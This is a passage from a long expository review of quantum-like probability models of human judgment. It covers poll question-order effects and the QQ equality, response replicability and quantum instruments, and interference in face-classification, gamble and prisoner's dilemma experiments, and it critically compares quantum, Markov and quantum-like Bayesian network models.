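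The Gingrich–Dole poll needs a different mechanism, because the gap between the two men widened from 21 points to 31. One possibility is that some people who hold the same view of both men exaggerate the contrast when the second question invites a comparison. After calling Dole honest, they say no to Gingrich, or after calling Gingrich dishonest, they say yes to Dole. If 15% of such people do this, the model matches all eight shares to within about a point. It violates the equality by about 2 points, again less than the poll's standard error of 3.5.

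The quantum rule's advantage is that it requires the equality to hold exactly, while these classical mechanisms do not once the rates are unequal. But the violations these mechanisms allow are products of small numbers, so a single poll of ordinary size will usually miss them. Pooling the 26 surveys about the president and the country would allow a sharper test, cutting the standard error to under 1 point if the surveys are typical in size.

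### Noisy memories

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts start from a different classical model, in which people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit. Each example has a probability d of being miscounted, so on average a true probability P produces the estimate

(1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.74. Costello and Watts (2017) allow for order effects in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning* by letting an earlier question influence which examples come to mind for the next one. They argue that the model then accounts for the QQ equality and for regularities in numerical probability ratings that the quantum model gets wrong.

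One of these regularities concerns the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should be zero under classical probability. Costello and Watts calculated it from people's ratings and found an average of 0.01. The sum P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should also be zero, but it averaged 0.26, and the matching sum for B averaged 0.23. The noise model explains the difference by a bias of d in each estimate. The first sum adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the biases cancel. The other two sums each add two estimates and subtract only one, which leaves a surplus of d.

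In the quantum model, the three sums must add up to zero, whichever question a person considers first when judging a combination. They add up to 0.50, which is strong evidence against the quantum model of polls as an account of numerical ratings, at least in a version without its own noise. This result doesn't bear directly on yes-no answers, and the noise model needed an extra assumption about memory to produce any order effect.

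### A stricter test of the simplest models

The QQ equality holds in every model that updates by the Lüders rule, whatever the dimensions. It therefore can't show whether the simplest kind, with one axis for each answer, is good enough. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived a stricter requirement for that kind of model from the symmetry of its conditional probabilities. With two axes per question and a single angle between them, four conditional probabilities must be equal:

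P(B yes | A yes) = P(A yes | B yes) = P(B no | A no) = P(A no | B no)

They call these equalities, together with the corresponding ones for differing answers, the Grand Reciprocity equations. The Clinton–Gore poll violates them badly. The figures for "yes" followed by "yes" are 92% against 74%, and those for "no" followed by "no" are 62% with Clinton first and 89% with Gore first.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues applied the test to the 72 data sets of Wang and colleagues. Four probabilities make six pairs, so they tested six differences in each data set and applied a conservative correction for the number of tests. A single significant difference is enough to reject the simplest quantum-like model. They rejected it for 65 of the 72 data sets, and in the median data set four of the six differences were significant. The other seven data sets showed no order effect, so a classical model can explain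 them and the quantum-like model isn't needed.

The paper also argues that these equations hold for a population whose members have different angles between the two questions, because averaging preserves an equality. This argument fails for the percentages a poll reports. Suppose that half of the respondents say yes to Clinton with probability 0.9 and give the same answer for Gore with probability 0.9, whichever answer they gave for Clinton. For the other half, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. Each person obeys the equations, but 86% of those who say yes to Clinton also say yes to Gore, while only 54% of those who say no to Clinton also say no to Gore, because the two groups contain different mixtures of people. (This counterexample is not from the paper.) The test therefore refutes models in which everyone shares one angle, but it does not rule out a population of simple respondents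 with different angles.

Proponents can reply more directly that answers occupy larger subspaces, as in Wang and Busemeyer's general model. The four conditional probabilities then do not have to match, but the QQ equality must still hold. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should concentrate on such models.

They warn, however, that data that pass the QQ test but fail the stricter one don't show that a larger model fits. Researchers have to specify its dimensions and parameters and test predictions other than the one it was built to explain. Physicists who assign several dimensions to one measurement result can usually justify them, for instance by applying a magnetic field that splits the result into distinct ones. Psychologists would need a comparable way to separate the states hidden within a single "yes".

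Boyer-Kassem and colleagues suggest looking for elementary questions whose answers have one axis each. Pothos and Busemeyer have proposed something similar for emotions, with single axes for the most basic feelings and larger subspaces for broad ones such as happiness. If researchers could identify such questions, their conditional probabilities would have to be symmetric, so the larger models could be tested and possibly refuted.

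## Repeated questions and more general update rules

The respondents in the Clinton–Gore poll answered two questions each. If the interviewer had then repeated the first, most would presumably have given the same answer as before. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Khrennikov, Basieva, Dzhafarov and Busemeyer (2014) call this tendency response replicability and show that the Lüders rule can't account for both this tendency and order effects.

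### Why the Lüders rule excludes the combination

When the same question comes twice in a row, the Lüders rule guarantees the same answer, because the first answer moves the belief state into the matching subspace. A difficulty arises when a different question comes in between. In the earlier example with axes at 45 degrees, a respondent who says yes to Gore and then answers the Clinton question has only a 0.5 probability of saying yes to Gore again.

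Larger subspaces don't remove the problem. Let A and B be the projectors for "yes" to the two questions, and A′ the projector for "no" to A. Suppose respondents are certain to repeat their answer to A after answering B.

1. A respondent who says yes to A and then yes to B ends up in the direction of BAψ. A second "yes" to A is certain only if this vector already lies in A's "yes" subspace, where projecting with A changes nothing. So ABAψ = BAψ.
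2. A respondent who says no to A and then yes to B ends up in the direction of BA′ψ. A second "no" to A is certain only if this vector lies in A's "no" subspace, and projecting with A then removes all of it. So ABA′ψ = 0.
3. Because A and A′ add up to 1, ABψ = ABAψ + ABA′ψ, which is BAψ + 0.

The probability of two yeses, which is the squared length of BAψ or ABψ depending on the order, is therefore the same either way. The same reasoning covers the other pairs of answers, so there is no order effect. (The 2014 proof takes a slightly longer route. It requires repetition for all belief states close to the respondent's own and concludes that A and B commute.)

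Khrennikov and colleagues don't expect people to repeat their answers to every question. Someone who wants a chocolate bar may change their mind after being asked "Do you want to lose weight?" The researchers do expect repeated answers to questions like those about Clinton and Gore, where a different answer a moment later would seem bizarre.

The conflict is exact, but it can be very small, as a calculation that is not from the paper shows. A four-dimensional space can be divided into two planes. In the first, which carries 78% of the probability, the "yes" axes for Clinton and Gore are 6 degrees apart. In the second, they are 83 degrees apart, so trusting one man usually goes with distrusting the other. If the belief state lies 37.5 degrees from Clinton's "yes" axis in the first plane and 63 degrees from it in the second, the model matches all eight shares in the Clinton–Gore poll to within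 half a point. Only about 2.3% of respondents would change their answer on hearing the first question again. The poll therefore counts against the Lüders rule only if almost nobody changes their answer.

### Separating the answer from the change it causes

Under the Lüders rule, one projector determines both the probability of an answer and the state that follows. More general rules from physics separate the two.

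One way to loosen the rule is to allow unreliable answers. Suppose the woman who is considering whether she is happy gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Her belief state has coordinates of 0.8 and 0.6 on the happy and unhappy axes, so she answers "happy" with probability 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.612. This calculation replaces the projector H for "happy" with the operator 0.9H + 0.1H′, where H′ is the projector for "unhappy". The operator for the answer "unhappy" is 0.1H + 0.9H′. Such a set of operators, one for each answer, is a positive-operator-valued measure, or POVM. The operators must add up to 1 and never give a negative probability, but they don't have to be projectors.

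A POVM leaves open what happens to the belief state after the answer. An instrument settles this too. For each answer x, it specifies an operation I(x) on the density matrix ρ. The probability of the answer is Tr[I(x)ρ], and the new state is

ρ′ = I(x)ρ / Tr[I(x)ρ]

The Lüders rule is the instrument in which I(x)ρ = EρE. Davies and Lewis introduced instruments in 1970 because they wanted a theory of measurement that did not assume repeatable results.

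Two instruments can share a POVM and still change the woman's beliefs differently. When she answers "happy", one instrument moves her state part of the way to the happy axis. It multiplies her coordinates by √0.9 and √0.1 and rescales them to 0.97 and 0.24, so she would repeat the answer with probability 0.85. Another instrument moves her state all the way to the happy axis, as if saying it had convinced her, and she would then repeat the answer with probability 0.9.

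Models in which people may change their answer to a repeated question suit the perception of faint signals. In a 1962 experiment by Atkinson, Carterette and Kinchla, which Khrennikov and colleagues reanalyse, 24 observers judged which of two fields of light was brighter. When the fields were identical, the observers said "left" half of the time. When they saw an identical pair again after answering "left", they repeated that answer only 53% of the time.

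POVMs don't solve the problem with opinion polls, however. Khrennikov and colleagues prove that atomic instruments, which use a single matrix to change the state for each answer, as in the partial shift, can guarantee repeated answers only if the POVM consists of projectors. Basieva and Khrennikov (2015), in *On a possibility to combine the order effect with sequential reproducibility*, found that these instruments could not produce order effects and repeated answers together.

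The more general instruments are easiest to understand through indirect measurement. The modeller lets the belief state interact with a second system, the probe, and then reads only the probe. The probe works like a pointer on a dial. Suppose it starts at "no" and moves to "yes" if the woman is happy. After the interaction, the joint state of the woman and the pointer is 0.8 (happy, pointer at "yes") + 0.6 (unhappy, pointer at "no"). The modeller finds the pointer at "yes" with probability 0.64, and her state is then on the happy axis, as it would be under the Lüders rule. But the interaction could also change her state in another way, for example by making her more anxious about her job. The pointer would end at "yes" just as often, but her later answers would be different.

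Masanao Ozawa proved in 1984 that indirect measurement can produce exactly the instruments that satisfy a mathematical condition called complete positivity. In psychology, the probe used in such a measurement can represent the answer a respondent types into a computer.

### Respondents who adjust their other opinion

Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, used an indirect measurement to combine order effects with repeated answers. Their model has four basic states, one for each combination of opinions on the two questions. Respondents answer according to their current opinion, and this sets their other opinion to the opposite. With Clinton and Gore as the questions, and the opinion on Clinton written first, the changes are:

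| Opinions before | After the Clinton question | After the Gore question |
|---|---|---|
| No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| Yes, no | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes |

After one answer, every respondent is in the state "no, yes" or "yes, no" and stays there, so everyone repeats their answers however often the interviewer returns to a question. The order of the questions still matters, because a respondent who trusts both Clinton and Gore says yes to whichever man comes first and no to the other. The order effect disappears only if as many respondents trust both men as trust neither.

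The projectors for the two questions commute in this model, so the questions are compatible and a single joint distribution describes the initial opinions. The order effect comes entirely from how answering changes the respondent. Ozawa and Khrennikov regard this as the main lesson of the problem and a striking contrast with Wang and Busemeyer's original explanation, which relied on incompatible questions. They wrote that the quantum approach to psychology was saved, though perhaps only for a while.

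As a description of the poll, the model is hopeless. Nobody in it ever gives the same answer about both men, whereas more than three quarters of Gallup's respondents did. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2020), in *Modeling combination of question order effect, response replicability effect, and QQ-equality*, therefore divided people into three types. Combined with the four pairs of opinions, this gives 12 basic states. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, describe the types:

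- People of type 0 answer both questions without changing either opinion.
- People of type 1 set their other opinion to the opposite of the answer they have just given, as in the four-state model.
- People of type 2 set their other opinion to match the answer they have just given.

Type 1 people always give different answers to the two questions, and type 2 people always give the same answer to both. Question order doesn't affect type 0 people. The share of people who give the same answer to both questions is therefore identical in both orders, which is the QQ equality. Everyone also repeats their first answer when the first question is asked again.

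The Clinton–Gore poll shows how few people need to adjust. Suppose that 90.5% of respondents are of type 0. Of the whole sample, 48.9% are type 0 people who trust both men, 21.4% trust neither, 17.7% trust only Gore and 2.5% trust only Clinton. Another 7.4% are type 2 people who trust only Gore, and the remaining 2.1% are type 1 people who trust both. If Clinton comes first, the 7.4% say no to him and then no to Gore. If Gore comes first, they say yes to both. These proportions reproduce all eight shares to within about 0.2 points. (They are one solution among many and do not come from the paper.)

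Busemeyer and colleagues point out that every respondent in the 12-state model starts with definite opinions. Modellers can start respondents in a superposition instead, but the predictions are the same as for a mixture of people with definite opinions. The model is formulated with quantum instruments, but its predictions do not depend on superposition or interference.

Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, argue that modelling human judgment requires measurements that are sharp, repeatable and non-projective. A measurement is sharp if projectors give its probabilities, with no extra noise in the answers, and repeatable if asking again immediately gives the same answer. It is non-projective if the new state differs from the one the Lüders rule gives. The type 2 respondents who trust only Gore illustrate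 this kind of measurement. After saying no to Clinton, they move to "no, no", which lies in the subspace for that answer. The Lüders rule would have left them at "no, yes", because that state already fits the answer. Measurements of this class can satisfy the QQ equality or violate it.

### Respondents who remember their answers

Busemeyer and Peter Bruza instead kept the Lüders rule and incompatible questions, and added a memory of the answers already given. When a question is repeated, some respondents copy their earlier answer from memory. Others think about the question again, and the Lüders rule gives the probabilities of their answers. Memory plays no part in the first two answers, so the QQ equality still holds.

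In the 2025 paper, Busemeyer and colleagues propose a third model, with a two-dimensional belief state and nine memory states. For each question, the memory holds a "yes", a "no" or nothing. Respondents repeat a stored answer if they have one and otherwise consult the belief state, so everyone in this model gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

Khrennikov and colleagues anticipated this sort of solution in 2014. They accepted that respondents may simply remember their earlier answers and not want to contradict themselves. But a modeller who brings in memory has to explain why it doesn't interfere where the quantum rule works well, and why a similarly ordinary account, such as the first question reminding people of something, couldn't replace the quantum model of order effects altogether. The memory models partly explain the first, since respondents in a two-question poll have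 no earlier answer to the same question to recall, but they don't explain the second.

### Do people repeat themselves?

The 2014 paper called repetition "almost certain" but acknowledged that no systematic experiment had tested it. Brody also objected to the assumption in 2023. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) reported the first direct test. Busemeyer and Wang recruited 325 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used 12 pairs of topics that had produced order effects in earlier research.

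For each pair of topics, participants rated their opinion on A, then B, then A again, on a slider from 0 to 100. In one pair, the questions were whether they approved of the way Barack Obama was doing his job and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. To make the first answer harder to remember, the researchers had participants memorise a three-digit number with each of the first two questions and type in both numbers before the third. The third question included a reminder that they had just thought about B and asked what they thought about A "AT THIS MOMENT".

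Most people changed their rating of A when asked again. For each person, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the differences between the two ratings across all 12 topics. It averaged about 10 points, but was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter.

Busemeyer and Wang also tested a more specific prediction from their earlier quantum model of rating scales, that the two answers to A correlate more weakly with each other when the answers to A and B correlate more weakly. Across the 12 topics, these two correlations followed the predicted pattern, with a correlation of 0.86 between them. For 10 of the 12 topics, the second rating of A also correlated more strongly with the rating of B than the first had (p = 0.04).

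These results don't settle the dispute. Few people can return a slider with 101 positions to exactly the same place, so it will register small changes that have nothing to do with opinion. Busemeyer and Wang argue that two ratings of A made back to back could distinguish measurement error from the quantum model, because measurement error would make them differ slightly, whereas the Lüders rule predicts that they would match perfectly. But they did not include that condition because they feared that participants would recall the number they had just given and that the time between the two ratings would be shorter.

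Measurement error could also produce the correlation of 0.86. Where people's opinions are vague, their slider positions will scatter, which weakens the correlation of A both with B and with itself. A's tendency to move closer to B is harder to explain as random error. However, the wording invited participants to reconsider A in light of B, which is why Busemeyer and colleagues call the results controversial in their 2025 paper. They add that there is "very scant evidence" even for the assumption that people repeat an answer given moments earlier.

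Yes-no answers would be a better test of the claim that people contradict themselves. Even when A and B differ as much as the researchers allowed, the quantum model that Busemeyer and Wang used predicts that only 10% of people will cross from one side of the scale to the other. If the true figure is nearer the 2.3% calculated above for Clinton and Gore, and 2% of people change their answer through carelessness anyway, an experiment would need roughly 900 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

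Khrennikov (2023), in *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling*, counts the 2017 study as the only test so far and would like to see more, because experiments on repeated questions could show whether people reason by non-classical logic. In *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect* (2022), Ozawa and Khrennikov prove that people who update by projection repeat their answers if and only if their beliefs obey the distributive law of logic. By this law, "Clinton is honest, and Gore is honest or not" means the same as "both are honest, or Clinton is honest and Gore is not". The law fails in a plane with separate axes for the two men, where the first statement corresponds to Clinton's "yes" axis but the second corresponds to no direction at all, because no direction lies on both a Clinton axis and a Gore axis. The experiments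 would reveal people's logic only if people update by projection, since respondents with a good memory would repeat themselves whatever their logic.

### What a freer rule costs

General instruments don't impose the QQ equality on a two-question poll, even if they must also guarantee repeated answers. For example, each respondent could carry two completed answer sheets, one for use if Clinton comes first and one for use if Gore does, and read every answer from the sheet that the first question selects. A modeller can reproduce any results for the two orders by handing out the sheets in the right proportions, and respondents always repeat their earlier answers. An instrument can represent this scheme with one axis for each pair of sheets and one for each possible sheet in use. It would fit the Rose–Jackson baseball poll, which violates the equality, as easily as the Clinton–Gore poll.

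Tull and Ozawa prove that even classical instruments can fit essentially any data from questions asked in sequence. They note that modellers can instead use simpler rules, such as Bayesian updating, the Lüders rule and POVMs with their standard updates, which have fewer parameters and can therefore fail to fit the data. But none of these rules can produce both order effects and the same answer when a question is repeated.

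The 12-state model falls between the two, since it can match any pair of poll results that satisfies the QQ equality, and no others. This restriction comes from Ozawa and Khrennikov's choice of types. People of types 1 and 2 adjust their opinions in the same way after either answer and in either question order. If some people adjusted only after a "yes", the equality would generally fail. Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the Lüders rule without assuming anything about how people adjust, so its success in the polls supports their model more than the 12-state model, which Ozawa and Khrennikov built to reproduce the equality.

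Khrennikov recalls the physicist Anton Zeilinger asking, "Why should it be precisely the quantum mechanics formalism?" The question is a serious one for the 12-state model, which hardly needs the quantum formalism because its questions are compatible and its opinions are definite. The memory models keep incompatible questions, and researchers could test them against the 12-state model by asking A, B and A again, then asking what the respondent said the first time. In the 12-state model, the opinion itself preserves the earlier answer, so the answer people remember giving should match what they now think. In the memory models, a person can remember calling Clinton honest but no longer be sure that he is after thinking about Gore.

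## Experiment: classifying a face before deciding how to treat it

In the polls, respondents answered both questions and only the order varied, but an experimenter can also leave one question out. By the law of total probability, people who skip a question should behave, on average, like people who answer it. In 2000 the psychologist James Townsend and colleagues tested this prediction on 138 people who judged faces. The responses of 38 people deviated from it to a statistically significant degree with one kind of face, and those of 34 did with another. Chance alone would have produced about 7 such deviations for each kind.

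Townsend's group published its test statistics but not how often people chose each answer, so Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky repeated the experiment with 26 students (*Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*, 2009).

### Adoks and Lorks

The students imagined that NASA had sent them to a planet with two peoples, the Adoks and the Lorks. According to the instructions, Adoks tend to have round faces and thin lips and to be friendly, while Lorks tend to have narrow faces and thick lips and to be hostile. The students then looked at 34 altered photographs of men. They classified a face as Adok or Lork, chose to be friendly or defensive towards it, or did both. The paper calls Adoks "good" and Lorks "bad", and it calls the friendly action "withdraw" and the defensive action "attack".

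A wide face had a 60% chance of being good and a narrow face a 40% chance. Withdrawing was the right response to 70% of good faces and 30% of bad ones. In the first six blocks of trials the students answered both questions about each face, in one order or the other, and learned whether they were right only after the second answer. In the seventh and last block they answered a single question about each face. The table compares students who classified a face and then acted with students who only acted:

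| Faces | Classified as good | Attacked after "good" | Attacked after "bad" | Attacked, total after classifying | Attacked without classifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 17% | 41% | 63% | 59% | 69% |
| Wide | 84% | 35% | 52% | 37% | 39% |

For narrow faces, the law of total probability gives an attack rate of 0.17 × 0.41 + 0.83 × 0.63 = 0.59. The students attacked 69% of the time when nobody asked them to classify the face, and 20 of the 26 differed in this direction (p = 0.018). No weighted average of 41% and 63% can equal 69%, because 69% is higher than both. For wide faces the law holds almost exactly.

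The students treated their guess at a face's label as if it were a fact about the face. A student who followed Bayes's rule would have ignored the guess, because it added no information. Attacking was right for 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of narrow faces, whichever label the student guessed.

### The interference angle

In a quantum-like model, the two routes to an attack, through "good" and through "bad", can reinforce or cancel each other when the student has not classified the face. The interference formula gives

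0.69 = 0.59 + 2 cos θ √(0.07 × 0.52)

The square root is 0.19, so cos θ is about 0.26 and θ is about 1.31 radians, or 75 degrees. Because θ is a free parameter, it can be chosen to fit any attack rate between 21% and 97%. For wide faces, the fitted angle is about 88 degrees, which gives almost no interference.

The simplest quantum-like model fails on the wide faces for a different reason. It has two axes for the category and two for the action in a single plane, so the attack rates after "good" and after "bad" must add up to 1, a property called double stochasticity. For narrow faces they add up to 1.04, which is close. For wide faces they add up to 0.87, more than three standard errors below 1 if each trial counts as independent. Changing θ doesn't help, because neither rate depends on it.

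Busemeyer and colleagues fitted this model to the narrow faces by setting the two rates to 0.40 and 0.60. They also averaged the data over both question orders, so their cos θ is 0.333 instead of 0.26. They rejected the model because of the wide-face data and the equivalent classical model because of the narrow-face data.

### Two models of deliberation

Their larger models have four states: good and attack, good and withdraw, bad and attack, bad and withdraw. In the classical version, a Markov model, a student is always in exactly one state and jumps between states at random while thinking. The four probabilities, written as a column P, change according to

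dP/dt = KP

where K is a table of jump rates. In the quantum version the student can be in a superposition of the four states. The four coordinates ψ follow Schrödinger's equation,

dψ/dt = −iHψ

and the Born rule converts them into probabilities when the student acts.

The models differ on what happens when a student isn't asked to classify the face. In the Markov model, the student still silently settles on good or bad, so the attack rate is a weighted average of the rates after "good" (41%) and after "bad" (63%). Silent classifications may split differently from spoken ones, but no weighted average of the two rates can reach 69%. In the quantum model, the student has not settled on either, and the state is √0.17 times the "good" state plus √0.83 times the "bad" one.

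That superposition alone does not produce interference. Both K and H have a part that moves the student towards the most rewarding action for each category. With only this part, the route through "good" ends on the axis for "good and attack" and the route through "bad" ends on the axis for "bad and attack". These axes are perpendicular, so the quantum model gives the same average as the Markov model.

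Busemeyer and colleagues therefore added a part that moves beliefs towards actions, so that someone inclined to attack comes to see the face as bad. They took the idea from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their beliefs to suit their behaviour. Each route now spreads over both attack axes, so the two routes can interfere. Adding the same part to the Markov model makes no difference, because that model still averages the two routes.

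The parameter γ sets the strength of this drift. For wide faces the researchers set γ to 0, which removes the interference, and the model matches all four averages. For narrow faces they estimated γ at 0.96. The model then gives attack rates of 40% after "good", 61% after "bad" and 74% without classification, compared with 43%, 63% and 69% in the data averaged over both orders. It overstates the effect of classifying, giving 17 percentage points instead of 10.

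Each fit uses three free parameters to match four numbers, which the paper calls "not very impressive at this point". The paper also doesn't explain why interference should appear with narrow faces but not with wide ones. The other parameters are supposed to reflect the payoffs of each action for each category, which were the same for both kinds of face. Yet the estimated payoff for "good" favours withdrawing when the face is wide and attacking when it is narrow.

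A classical model can also fit the results if it doesn't assume that students silently classify the face when they aren't asked to. Busemeyer and colleagues mention a Markov model with a fifth state, neither good nor bad, that students enter only when they don't have to classify. They set it aside because it would fit any result of this experiment.

### The last block

The trials that began with the action question raise a doubt about the effect itself. Students in those trials attacked 60% of narrow faces before being asked to classify them, but in the last block they attacked 69%. Both figures come from answers to the same question at the same point in a trial, and under the Lüders rule a later question can't affect the answer to an earlier one.

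Busemeyer and colleagues suppose, following Townsend, that students silently classified a face before acting if they knew they would have to classify it, but not otherwise. When they recalculated the trials where students acted first and classified afterward as if classification had come first, the results closely matched those from trials where it did. This is possible, but the action-only trials all came in the last block, in a new format and after more than 200 faces with feedback. By then, students may have become more willing to attack narrow faces, which was the better choice. The researchers saw no systematic change over the first six blocks, but mixing action-only trials into those blocks would have guarded better against this problem.

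A newer experiment avoids this problem by giving the two procedures to different people. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, showed 192 people images that an AI system had supposedly labelled. Some participants had to agree or disagree with the system, while others only acknowledged its advice. All then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to leave such decisions to the AI. Those who had agreed or disagreed gave higher ratings, and the results violated the law of total probability at most of the seven time limits, with the largest violations at 5 and 25 seconds. To get probabilities from the ratings, Humr and Canan counted 75 or more as a decision to delegate, a cut-off based on earlier research on trust. Cut-offs of 50 or 60 gave larger violations.

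### Gambles and opponents with an unknown outcome

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage stated the sure-thing principle, which resembles the law of total probability but concerns choices. If you would do something knowing that an event had happened, and would also do it knowing that it hadn't, you should do it without knowing. Tversky and Shafir tested this in 1992 with a coin toss that won $200 or lost $100. Participants imagined that they had just played once and decided whether to play again. After a win 69% chose to play again, and after a loss 59% did, but only 36% did when they didn't know the result. They called this drop the disjunction effect.

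They had a classical explanation, based on the theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Suppose that a lost dollar counts two and a half times as much as a gained one. (The weight is illustrative.)

- After a win, stopping is worth 200. Playing leads to a total of $400 or $100, worth 250 on average.
- After a loss, stopping is worth −250. Playing leads to a gain of $100 or a loss of $200, worth −200 on average.
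- With the result unknown, people drop the first toss from the calculation. Stopping is worth 0, and playing is worth (200 − 250)/2 = −25.

The same person plays in both known cases and stops in the unknown one. The explanation needs the further assumption that people treat an unknown result as zero, not as a win or a loss.

The prisoner's dilemma gave a similar pattern, with players defecting least when they did not know the opponent's move. Busemeyer and colleagues applied their four-state model to the gambles, games and faces, and report that it fits all three approximately. In the games, a player who leans towards defecting comes to expect the opponent to defect.

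For the prisoner's dilemma, however, the model has a limit that they do not discuss. Its deliberation only rotates the state, so the rate of cooperation with an unknown opponent can't exceed the sum of the rates when the opponent is known to cooperate and known to defect, just as under the Lüders rule alone. The table applies this limit to results from four studies, collected by Moreira and Wichert (2016) in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*. The last column is calculated from those results, not taken from either paper.

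| Study | Defected, opponent defected | Defected, opponent cooperated | Defected, unknown | Lowest rate the model allows, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% |
| Li and Taplin, 2002 | 82% | 77% | 72% | 59% |
| Busemeyer and others, 2006 | 91% | 84% | 66% | 75% |
| Hristova and Grinberg, 2008 | 97% | 93% | 88% | 90% |

The model can match only Li and Taplin's average, though the gap for Hristova and Grinberg is small enough to be sampling error. The model can also match the result for Tversky and Shafir's gambles, since its prediction could go as low as 28%.

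The effect is also less dependable than the early studies suggested. Three of Li and Taplin's seven games showed no violation. Anton Kühberger and colleagues repeated the gambles in 2001 in several ways, once with real money, and found no significant effect.

In *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos studied which conditions matter for the effect. They recruited paid online workers and used imaginary stakes, ranging from a $50 win or $25 loss to a $400 win or $200 loss. In their main experiment, 822 people passed the attention checks. About half decided first on gambles where they knew the earlier result, then on gambles where they didn't. The other half did the reverse.

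People who began with the unknown results were more willing to play when the result was unknown than after either a win or a loss, the opposite of what Tversky and Shafir had found. Among people who began with the known results, the law of total probability held. Broekaert and colleagues then separately analyzed the 429 participants who had turned down at least one of ten stand-alone gambles. In this more cautious group, those who began with the known results showed the usual disjunction effect, but it was weak (p = 0.045, or 0.062 after a correction for ties). The opposite effect was strong among those who began with the unknown results.

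The interference changes sign with the order of the blocks, so it can't be a fixed property of the gamble, and a single θ can't describe it. The reference-point explanation also fails because it predicts only a drop. Broekaert and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a Markov model and a quantum-like model, all of which let earlier gambles influence later ones. Only the quantum-like model described all the main features of the data, and it needed that carry-over term to do so. The order effect may also have a more ordinary cause, since people who have already refused or accepted several gambles may try to be consistent.

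### Plans and second thoughts

A different inconsistency allowed a more careful comparison of models. In *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, Barkan and Busemeyer had people play one gamble and then offered them a second. Before the first gamble, participants planned whether they would take the second if they won and if they lost. When they made the actual choice after the first gamble, many didn't follow their plans. Some had planned to play again after a win but declined, while others had planned to stop after a loss but played. Barkan and Busemeyer explained the change by a shift in the reference point once the win or loss had become real.

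In 2015 Busemeyer, Wang and Richard Shiffrin compared a quantum model of such reversals with the standard account, in which the reference point shifts. They used a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed choices under one model divided by their probability under the other. Each probability is averaged over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by their prior plausibility. A model that could fit almost any result therefore assigns little probability to each one, and it scores poorly even if some parameter values fit the data perfectly. This deals with the objection that a free θ can match any figure. Moreira and Wichert report that the Bayes factor favored the quantum model.

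The result is better evidence than a close fit with hand-picked parameters, but it depends on the priors chosen for the parameters and ranks only the two models compared.

### Quantum-like Bayesian networks

Each of these models is built for one task. Moreira and Wichert wanted a general tool, so they started from Bayesian networks, which artificial intelligence researchers use to reason about many uncertain facts at once. A network has a node for each fact and an arrow from each fact to the ones it influences. In an example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can lead a neighbour to phone. Each node has a table giving the probability of its fact for every combination of its direct causes. Finding the probability of a burglary given the phone call involves multiplying the table entries for each combination of the unobserved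 facts and adding up the products.

The quantum-like version replaces each probability with an amplitude, which is the probability's square root multiplied by a phase factor. It adds the products of these amplitudes before squaring the magnitude of the total, so every pair of combinations can interfere. With N yes-no facts there can be 2ᴺ phases, too many to fit by hand when N is large.

Moreira and Wichert set the phases by a rule of thumb. In prisoner's dilemma data averaged over five studies, with even odds on the opponent's move, the two routes to defecting have probabilities of 0.435 and 0.370, and the two routes to cooperating have 0.065 and 0.130. The rule treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and measures the angle between the arrows, which is 0.40 radians. It then sets θ to π, to π minus that angle or to π minus half of it, depending on the shape of the triangle that the arrows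 form. Here θ is π − 0.40 = 2.74, and the network predicts 72% defection, compared with an observed average of 64%.

The network reaches such low figures by rescaling. For Shafir and Tversky's players, the interference reduces the score for defecting from 0.905 to 0.053 and the score for cooperating from 0.095 to 0.030. Since these no longer add to 1, the network divides each by their sum and gets 64% for defecting, against an observed 63%. The prediction depends on the ratio of two small numbers, so it is very sensitive to θ. In one of Li and Taplin's games, an error of 0.03 radians moved the prediction by 7 percentage points.

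Across seven studies of games and gambles, the rule's average error was 6.3%. A rival quantum model by Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette, which always uses an interference term of one quarter, had an average error of 16.5%. But Moreira and Wichert chose their rule's thresholds using the same kinds of experiment, so its results are partly fits rather than predictions. In the three of Li and Taplin's games without a violation, the network predicted defection rates of 81%, 72% and 72%, while the actual rates were 87%, 80% and 77%. A simple average of the known rates gives 88%, 80% and 80%.

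The face experiment tests the rule on data that were not used to build it, though this calculation is not in the paper. The rule sets θ to π for both kinds of face, so the network predicts attacks on 79% of narrow faces and 23% of wide ones. The students attacked 69% and 39%. The classical totals of 59% and 37% are as close to the students' rate for narrow faces and much closer for wide ones.

Wichert, Moreira and Bruza (2020), in *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, concede that the rescaling has no clear interpretation and makes the predictions overly sensitive. They replace it with a law of balance, under which interference adds as much probability to one answer as it takes from the other, as in a standard quantum model. They also choose the phase that leaves the outcome most uncertain, so they don't need to take thresholds from data. Under the law of balance, interference can at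 most double the probability of the less likely answer. This again limits the predicted rate of cooperation, and Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated more often than the limit allows.

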